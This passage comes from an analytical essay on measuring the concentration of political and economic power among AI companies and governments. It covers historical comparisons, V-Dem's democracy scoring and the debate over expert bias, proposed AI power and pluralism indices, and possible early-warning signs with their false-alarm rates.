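Pairs like these suggest explanations but can't confirm them, since any two countries or companies differ in many ways. Larger sets of cases are more reliable. Lamoreaux counts nearly 160 American combinations between 1896 and 1904, which absorbed about 1,800 firms. Roughly a third of the combinations began with more than 70% of their market, and most are now little known.

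Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) describes how even J. P. Morgan failed when he tried to combine some 336 railway, ferry and other firms in the north-east around the New Haven Railroad. The lawyer Louis Brandeis opposed the plan. The railroad took on so much debt that it stopped paying dividends in 1913, and a year later it agreed to give up many of its purchases.

Schaller's study and the research on oil avoid part of this problem because they include places where the supposed cause was absent. No comparable study of AI is possible yet.

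### How far do the comparisons reach?

Mukunda compares AI companies with the East India Company because both turned economic power into political power. He notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat with national leaders at the 2026 G7 summit, and argues that if executives can attend as equals, everyone else's representatives have less power. But the leaders had invited the executives and could stop inviting them. Parliament had a similar advantage over the East India Company because the Company needed a loan from it.

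StratNews Global's *Code Not Cannons* also compares AI companies to the East India Company, but notes that AI gives control through algorithms rather than territory. It claims that the Company first gained power through trade routes and revenue systems rather than conquest, which leaves out the battles it fought before it was granted the right to collect Bengal's taxes. No AI company has an army, but Mukunda suggests, based on the role of drones in Ukraine, that such a company might not need a quarter of a million soldiers. If so, it would also avoid the risk of its soldiers mutinying, as the East India Company's did.

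Communication is also faster now. The Company's directors waited months to learn what their officials had done, and that delay protected officials who disobeyed. The head of an AI company would not face that delay.

Investment in AI resembles investment in railways in its scale. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* reports that the United States spent 2.24% of its output a year on railways between 1870 and 1890, and cites an estimate that AI data centres will take the equivalent of 3.63% a year between 2025 and 2032. It predicts that only the best-financed companies will be able to compete at such costs, and that political power will follow economic power, as it did in the 1870s and 1880s. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

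Smith, in *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today*, considers the comparison with railways only half right, because tracks stayed useful for decades after their builders went bankrupt. Kshirsagar agrees and says AI chips stay useful for one to three years, so a newcomer could not build a business on a failed company's old equipment. He may be too pessimistic, since large cloud companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years, and buildings and power connections last longer. Kshirsagar acknowledges that open-weight models could also survive a crash.

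Kshirsagar's other argument is about who keeps the gains. A cloud company that also sells AI models can see which of its customers' products are heavily used and may sell similar products itself, whereas a railway could not tell which farms were thriving and seldom competed with them. No regulator limits what the cloud company charges. Competition between model developers currently limits prices, so his fear depends on that competition weakening.

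Others doubt that today's large technology companies will last as monopolies. A second Cato Institute paper argues that they became profitable by offering cheap or free products that people like, and calls legislating against highly speculative future harms a "fool's errand". Nokia's decline supports part of this view, since the company sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and had almost disappeared from the market six years later. Lamoreaux, who takes a middle position, would have regulators examine how large firms treat their competitors, so that the law does not punish a company for growing through better products.

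That approach takes time, because a company has to misbehave before anyone can prove it. Standard Oil was dominant for about three decades before the Supreme Court acted. Even the eight years Parliament took would be a long time in AI, since OpenAI released its first GPT model only in 2018, eight years before 2026. Regulators have one advantage over Parliament, which had no law ready when the Company became a tax collector in 1765. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any AI company had power comparable to the Company's.

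## Can political power be measured, and what would give early warning?

Having a law ready helps only if officials notice in time that they need it. Political power depends partly on things that, unlike sales or votes, nobody can count directly, such as whether a parliament really investigates ministers. Political scientists have long used expert judgements to score such things. Anyone tracking who gains power from AI can learn from their methods and from a dispute over whether the scores exaggerate.

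### How V-Dem scores a democracy

V-Dem, whose scores showed Hungary's decline, uses plain facts where it can. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but V-Dem needs experts to judge how far the legislature uses that right. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project looks for at least five experts to rate each indicator that requires judgment, for each country and year. At least three of the five should normally be nationals or permanent residents, and the project turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials.

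One question asks experts whether an election was free from violence between civilians. The five possible answers, in order, are "no", "not really", "somewhat", "almost" and "peaceful". A simple average would be misleading because experts set different thresholds for each answer.

Suppose an election sits at 6 on a scale of peacefulness from 0 to 10. A strict expert requires at least 7 to answer "almost", while a lenient one requires only 5. The strict expert therefore answers "somewhat" and the lenient one "almost", although they agree about the facts. Once V-Dem's statistical model has estimated both thresholds, it can place the election between 5 and 7.

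Estimating those lines requires cases that several experts have rated. About 600 experts have rated more than one country, and many also rate invented countries from short descriptions, which give everyone the same information. The model gives more weight to experts whose ratings look reliable, based partly on how they compare with other experts' ratings. This limits the effect of careless answers, but it may also reduce the influence of an expert who notices a danger before anyone else.

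The model produces a best estimate and a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right. V-Dem scored the United States at 0.75 on its Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 and at 0.57 (range 0.51 to 0.62) in 2025. The fall was about three times as large as the next largest that year. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 followed a bigger one-year drop. The largest drop was in the Netherlands in 1940.

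V-Dem treats two scores as really different if their ranges don't overlap. The American scores easily meet this test if the 2024 score was about as uncertain as the 2025 one, because the 2024 range would then have started near 0.69. But the test is fairly loose. If two scores have equal and independent errors, their ranges won't overlap about 16% of the time even when nothing has changed, which would mean about 28 false alarms a year among 179 countries. The real number should be much lower, because many of the same experts rate a country in consecutive years, so their errors partly cancel out.

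The scores also arrive late. They describe each country on 31 December, and V-Dem published the 2025 scores in March 2026, so a change in January can take 14 months to appear. According to V-Dem, experts rate election-specific indicators, such as fraud, only in election years, so the American scores for those indicators in 2025 still reflect the 2024 elections. This limited the fall in the country's Electoral Democracy Index, which was only 0.10.

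### Are the experts too gloomy?

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* reports that democracy for the average citizen of the world is back at its 1978 level. V-Dem's statement accompanying the same data is less alarming. It says that more countries declined than improved over the past decade, but most were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

Both can be true, because the report's headline is weighted by population and the statement gives every country equal weight. Suppose one country has a billion people and nine others have ten million each. If the large country's score falls by 0.2 and the others stay the same, the simple average across countries falls by 0.02, while the population-weighted average falls by 0.18.

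In 2024, the political scientists Little and Meng raised a more serious doubt in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They looked at facts that any qualified observer would record in the same way, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. The winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. Evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed.

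Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such facts do not capture, or constant news about Hungary and similar cases may have made experts gloomier about every country. V-Dem's model corrects for strict and lenient experts, but Little and Meng point out that it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. If all the experts became stricter, the model's estimates of democracy would fall.

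Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides disagree because they use different ranges of indicators. Little and Meng's are mostly about elections, whereas Freedom House's cover much more. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* largely supports the sceptics, finding no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that American experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about US democracy than other experts. This does not rule out expert bias, since both groups might be too pessimistic.

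*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pessimism about global democracy affects how experts rate their own countries. A random half of the 334 V-Dem experts answered questions about global democracy before questions about their own country, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If pessimism carries over, the first group should rate their own countries' recent trends more harshly.

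| Average rating of the trend, from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better) | Own country first | World first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the expert's country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Restaurants in the expert's country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (unlikely to be chance) |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts keep global trends separate from the subject they know best. Several of the researchers also run V-Dem, but the result is more credible because the team had registered its analysis in advance and Little and Meng had commented on the design.

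However, only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part in the experiment. The true effect on democracy ratings could be as large as −0.11, and a single question is a weak stimulus compared with years of headlines. Both groups had already read those headlines, and 88% of the experts believed that global democracy had declined. The result is evidence against a strong spillover from a reminder, but it can't rule out a slow shift in everyone's standards.

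The dispute matters less for a warning system than for a global average. A ruling party's defeat is easy to record, but Fidesz lost only after 16 years, and ruling parties in healthy democracies also win several elections in a row. V-Dem's score for Hungary, which relies on expert judgement, fell long before that defeat. Expert judgement can therefore give earlier warning, provided others can check the reasons for it.

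At present, readers often can't check why a country received a particular democracy score. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* asks why V-Dem recorded a decline in Ukraine under a government that held relatively free elections and arrested no opposition leaders, and concludes that "we can only guess". Maerz, a political scientist, notes that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores. She proposes using language models to gather background information with references for each country and question, which the experts would then check. This would make the scores easier to challenge, though a project that rated AI companies this way would depend on one of those companies for its evidence.

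### Power as a relation between two actors

V-Dem rates countries, but no comparable project rates the power that AI companies, governments and the public have over one another. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It starts from Robert Dahl's idea that power is always power over someone, so a company has no total amount of it. A company may have a great deal of power over a university that needs its computing and very little over a tax office.

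The proposed index would describe each relation along six dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's terms.

| Dimension | What it covers | The Pentagon's power over Anthropic in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that A could use | A large budget and legal powers |
| Means | How A uses them | A demand to allow "any lawful use", backed by threats |
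| Scope | What A could affect in B's behaviour | Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude |
| Degree | How far A changes the likelihood of that behaviour | Little or none, since Anthropic refused |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | Court cases, and the loss of a model its forces used |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply or refuse | Two prohibitions, or a contract and other business |

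The Pentagon's budget is many times Anthropic's revenue, so anyone measuring only resources would have predicted that Anthropic would give way. Kim and colleagues call resources "inert" by themselves, which is a good reason to record the other dimensions too.

Degree is the most informative dimension of power and the hardest to measure. Suppose a ministry has a 20% chance of adopting a rule if a company doesn't lobby for it and a 50% chance if the company does. The company's degree of power over that decision is 30 percentage points. But the ministry decides only once, and observers see only whether it adopted the rule. To estimate the difference, they would need many similar decisions, some with lobbying and some without.

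The cost to B also needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it as the cost of complying in their text, but as the cost of refusing in a diagram. An index would need to measure both, because A has leverage only to the extent that refusing costs B more than complying.

Kim and colleagues start with four groups. Academia trains AI researchers and evaluates systems. Civil society, which includes the general public, uses AI, supplies data and brings lawsuits. The technology sector builds and sells AI, and governments regulate, buy and fund it. The index has six dimensions for each of the 12 one-way relations between these groups, which makes 72 entries. If it split the technology sector into ten companies, as Kim and colleagues suggest it could, it would have 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries.

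That extra work would be worthwhile. If one technology company took over all the others, the sector's power over governments might stay the same, and an index with four groups would show no change. The government group needs to be split too, since a president who sidelines the courts gains power within it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector is gaining power over the other three groups, citing trends such as rising private investment and the spread of capable models. Their evidence is mostly about resources, and some of it could support the opposite conclusion, since cheap hardware and widely available models can also help universities and campaigners.

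A panel of experts would use the Delphi method to decide how to turn the dimensions into numbers. Its members would first discuss in an open session whether the index makes sense. Each member would then answer questions separately, in questionnaires and interviews, about which actors to include, what to measure, where to find data and whether the measures are comparable. After each round, the organisers would circulate an anonymous summary and members could revise their answers, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might otherwise defer to a famous engineer.

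The panel's answers could become stable and still be wrong. The panel would also include people from technology companies, who would help choose the measures of their own power, though Kim and colleagues would balance them with members from other groups. Their paper proposes a design but does not yet report any scores. They have taken the first of ten steps listed in an official handbook on composite indices.

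### A score for openness

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents the AI Pluralism Index and results from it. The index rates organisations that produce AI on how far the people affected by their systems can shape those systems. It gives equal weight to participation in decisions, inclusion (such as language support and accessibility), transparency and accountability. Mushkani intends it for policymakers, the public and organisations choosing an AI supplier.

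The scores count only evidence that anyone can inspect, such as minutes, audit reports or a published reply to a consultation. They exclude press releases and documents under a confidentiality agreement. This leaves many gaps, so Mushkani calculates three versions of each score. Suppose an index has ten indicators, and public evidence exists for four, with scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Treatment of the six unknown indicators | Calculation | Score |
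|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.30 |
| Leave them out | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Count them as 1 | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.90 |

In the pilot, which leaves out unknowns, OpenAI scored highest at 0.32, followed by Anthropic at 0.20. Stability AI, Mistral and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and UNICEF's innovation office were both near 0.14. The median producer had public evidence for only about 18% of the indicators.

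The ranking is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. Mushkani found evidence for about 40% of the indicators at OpenAI and 28% at Anthropic. If that evidence was spread evenly over the four pillars, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's anywhere from 0.06 to 0.78, so Anthropic could be well ahead of OpenAI or well behind it.

Mushkani acknowledges that a company could game the index by publishing documents without changing what it does. For example, a developer could hold a consultation, publish a table of replies and still build the product it had already planned. His rules reduce this risk by rewarding outside audits and records of what changed, but a large company can still produce more paperwork than a small one.

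The index also measures something narrower than power. Zuckerberg could improve Meta's score with better documentation without giving up any of his votes, and UNICEF's low score does not mean that it threatens anyone. The index would be most useful to a city comparing two suppliers, because the city could ask each for the missing documents before signing a contract.

### How weights decide who comes first

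A single score for power requires someone to decide how much each kind of power counts. Suppose actor A scores 80 out of 100 on compute and 20 on political access, while actor B scores 40 and 70.

| How the index combines the scores | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 50 | 55 | B |
| Average with weights of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for access | 62 | 49 | A |
| Square root of the product of the two scores | 40 | 53 | B |

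The lead switches between A and B when compute has a weight of about 0.56. An analyst can't determine from facts about A and B whether 0.5 or 0.6 is correct. With weights of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for political access, one extra point of compute offsets a loss of 2.3 points of political access, and few people would feel sure of that exchange rate.

The scale also affects the ranking. Suppose each company's compute score is its compute as a percentage of the largest owner's, and the largest owner, a third company, doubles its compute. A's score drops from 80 to 40 and B's from 40 to 20. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's total is now 34 and B's is 35, so B has overtaken A even though only the third company's compute changed.

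Adding and multiplying also reflect different ideas about power, because an average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, while a product stays low if any component is low. Half of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is a weighted average of five components (clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, suffrage and elected officials), and the other half is their product.

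Suppose a country scores 1 on both suffrage and elected officials, 0.9 on each of the two freedoms, but only 0.2 on clean elections. The weighted average is 0.75 and the product is 0.16, which gives a final score of 0.46. The product lowers the score to reflect the idea that everyone's right to vote is worth much less if the government rigs the count.

Coppedge and colleagues tried other formulas, and the results correlated with those of the official formula at 0.94 to 0.99. The choice of formula makes little difference because countries that do well on one component usually do well on the others. Power over AI may not follow that pattern. For example, cloud companies own most of the compute, while governments can pass laws and command armies. An index that compares them would therefore be much more sensitive to its weights.

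An index of AI power should therefore include a separate score for each dimension and show the rankings under a range of weights. An actor that leads on every dimension ranks first under any weights. If the order of some actors keeps changing with the weights, the index cannot rank them.

### Three kinds of check

A warning system could track whether the checks on powerful actors are weakening, without ranking the actors themselves. Rose Hadshar has discussed this approach on Forethought's podcast with Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British research funding agency. Hadshar's account, which builds on Ammann's ideas, groups the checks into three kinds.

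Formal rules include laws, courts and elections. Hard power is distributed when money, weapons and the ability to earn a living are spread over many people, so that some can resist the others. Access to information lets people find out what the powerful are doing, helped by the fact that true claims are often more convincing than false ones.

AI could weaken these checks even if nobody seeks power. Laws and elections might become too slow to constrain companies whose abilities change several times within one parliamentary term. One side might also gain a decisive military technology before it has automated much ordinary work, in which case employment figures would give no warning.

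Hadshar argues that the loss of one check on power makes the others easier to remove. A court ruling has less force if the government controls every armed body, and voters can't punish an abuse they never hear about. Warning signs in two different kinds of check at once should therefore cause more concern than two signs in the same kind.

### Five possible warning signs

| Warning sign | Check | Data source | Do data exist? | False alarm | How to game it |
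|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between a developer's internal and public AI | Information, hard power | Internal test results, outside evaluators | In part, mostly from developers | A developer holds back a dangerous model while it adds safeguards | Test internal models less, or release the best one to a handful of customers |
| One supplier's share of government functions | Formal rules, hard power | Contracts, agencies' lists of AI uses | In part, with secret work missing | The supplier runs many minor services that are easy to replace | Sell through several contractors |
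| Share of public revenue that comes from AI firms | Hard power | Tax and budget records | For broad industries, but seldom for AI firms | One year of unusual profits | Classify the income under another industry |
| Staff needed for coercive tasks | Hard power | Police and army staffing, exercises | Headcounts exist, staffing needs rarely | Drones take over searches for missing hikers | Keep people on the payroll who could no longer stop anything |
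| Time needed to replace a supplier or overturn a decision | Formal rules | Replacement drills, court records | For many courts, rarely for suppliers | A hard case takes long because judges examine it carefully | Rehearse with an easy system, or reject appeals quickly |

**The capability gap.** Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the developers. Restricted releases, which became more common in 2026, also make it harder to classify a model as internal or public, so a monitor should record who has access to a model as well as when the developer released it.

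**Government functions.** Suppose three contractors each run a third of a ministry's AI systems, and all three use the same developer's model. Procurement records would show three equal suppliers, but an interruption at that developer would stop all the systems. To detect this dependence, officials would have to ask each contractor which model it uses. They would also have to decide which functions matter most, because a system that pays pensions is more important than ten that answer questions about parking.

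**Public revenue.** The same percentage can describe very different changes. Suppose a state collects 100 units a year, of which AI firms pay 5.

| | From AI firms | From everyone else | AI firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| AI firms boom | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Wages collapse | 12 | 57 | 17% |

In the boom, the state still depends on its citizens for as much money as before, but in the collapse it has lost 40% of that money. A monitor should therefore report both amounts as well as the percentage. Drago and Laine's prediction about the intelligence curse fits the collapse much better than the boom.

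Counting police officers or soldiers can miss a fall in the number a government needs to enforce its orders. Suppose a force has 2,000 officers and needs 1,500 of them to enforce a curfew. If 30% refuse an unlawful order, only 1,400 remain and the curfew fails. With drones and automatic surveillance, the same curfew might need only 150 officers, whom the commander could choose from the 1,400 who are willing. The force would still have 2,000 officers. A legislature could ask for the minimum number of people each coercive task requires and how many refusals would stop it.

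**Replacement time** matters most when it runs past a deadline. If a ministry's contract ends in six months and a replacement takes 18, the ministry will have to accept the supplier's terms or go without the system for a year. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days shows what officials there thought feasible, or wanted to appear feasible. A ministry would get better evidence by actually moving one important system to another supplier as a drill.

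The speed of court rulings can mislead, too. A government that has filled the courts with allies may win every appeal within a week, so the monitor should also count how often people who challenge the government win.

None of the five signs provides much information about ordinary access to news. V-Dem already asks experts about government censorship of the media and other limits on expression, and a monitor could use the resulting scores.

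### How many alarms would be real?

Dangerous concentrations of power are rare, so even an accurate warning sign will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor follows 200 organisations, two of which are becoming entrenched. A sign that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false. A government that passed an emergency law after each alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

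If the errors of two signs are independent, a monitor that requires both at once would wrongly flag only 1% of harmless organisations, or about two, and would catch 81% of the real cases. Nearly half of its alarms would be real. But the errors probably won't be independent, because an AI boom could raise tax payments from AI firms and widen the gap between internal and public models in the same year. Signs from different kinds of check are more likely to fail for different reasons.

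The response can also match the strength of the warning. One sign might justify a request for documents, and two might justify a public hearing or a replacement drill. These steps do little harm if the warning is false. Breaking up a company or cancelling a major contract should require stronger evidence.

The 90% and 10% in this example are invented, and AI's short history can't yet supply real rates.

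### Who could measure what organisations keep secret?

Developers know most about their internal models, but they have reasons to understate a lead that might attract regulators or to exaggerate one that might attract investors. An auditor the company pays may hope to keep the contract. A government institute can demand more, but it is a poor judge of whether its own government is gaining too much power.

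It would probably be best for different bodies to measure different actors. A government institute could test companies' models, while auditors who answer to the legislature, including the opposition, could examine police and military systems. Tax offices already hold the revenue figures and could publish totals for AI firms without naming them, unless there are so few firms that readers could work out each one's tax bill.

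An evaluator can also publish a broad category instead of confidential details. For example, it could report whether a developer's unreleased models are less than three months, three to six months, or more than six months ahead of what the public can use. Rivals would learn little about how the models work. The evaluator would need access to every internal model, since a developer that chose which ones to show could hide its lead.

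Outsiders can partly check such reports against a company's use of chips, electricity and cloud computing, which is difficult to hide. Training a very capable model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud suppliers know how much computing a customer rents. This evidence can reveal a large project, but not what the resulting model can do.

Employees can reveal what documents leave out. Coppedge and colleagues keep the names of V-Dem's experts secret, partly to protect them from repression and partly because governments have a reason to influence their ratings. Anonymity is harder to preserve inside an AI company, because if only twelve people know about a model, the company can question all of them. Legal protection for employees who report to a regulator would therefore matter more than a promise of secrecy.

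Mushkani excludes confidential evidence because the people an AI system affects can't inspect it. That is reasonable for an index of openness, but it would leave a warning system without figures where it most needs them. His method of showing a range is still useful when information is missing. Suppose a police force has ten coercive tasks but will discuss only six, and reports that software can carry out one of those six without human help. The share software can carry out alone is then between 10% and 50%. Publishing that range puts some pressure on the force to disclose more, whereas publishing 17%, based only on the six reported tasks, would reward it for withholding the rest.

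Security services have legitimate reasons for keeping some secrets, so a monitor shouldn't treat every refusal to disclose as evidence of a plot. A group of legislators with security clearance could see the missing figures and state publicly whether they fall in the upper or lower half of the range. The statement would be more credible if members from opposing parties had to sign it.

### Why equal power is not the aim

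Kim and colleagues don't want their index to reach zero, because some differences in power are desirable. For example, a government should have more power to make regulations than a company does. If a court and a company had equal power over each other, the company could ignore every judgment it disliked.

Equality between two actors can also leave everyone else worse off. Suppose a government and a developer have equal power over each other and depend on each other too much to risk a dispute. The disparity between them is zero, but citizens may have almost no influence over either. A government could close its gap with the technology sector by taking over every frontier project, but that would concentrate power further.

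The purpose of an unequal power also matters, as does what its holder must do to keep it. A tax inspector has far more power over a shopkeeper than the shopkeeper has over the inspector. But the law limits what the inspector may demand, the shopkeeper can appeal, and voters can replace the minister in charge. If software took over the inspector's job and appeals began to take five years instead of five months, the tax office would have the same legal authority, but the shopkeeper would have much less protection.
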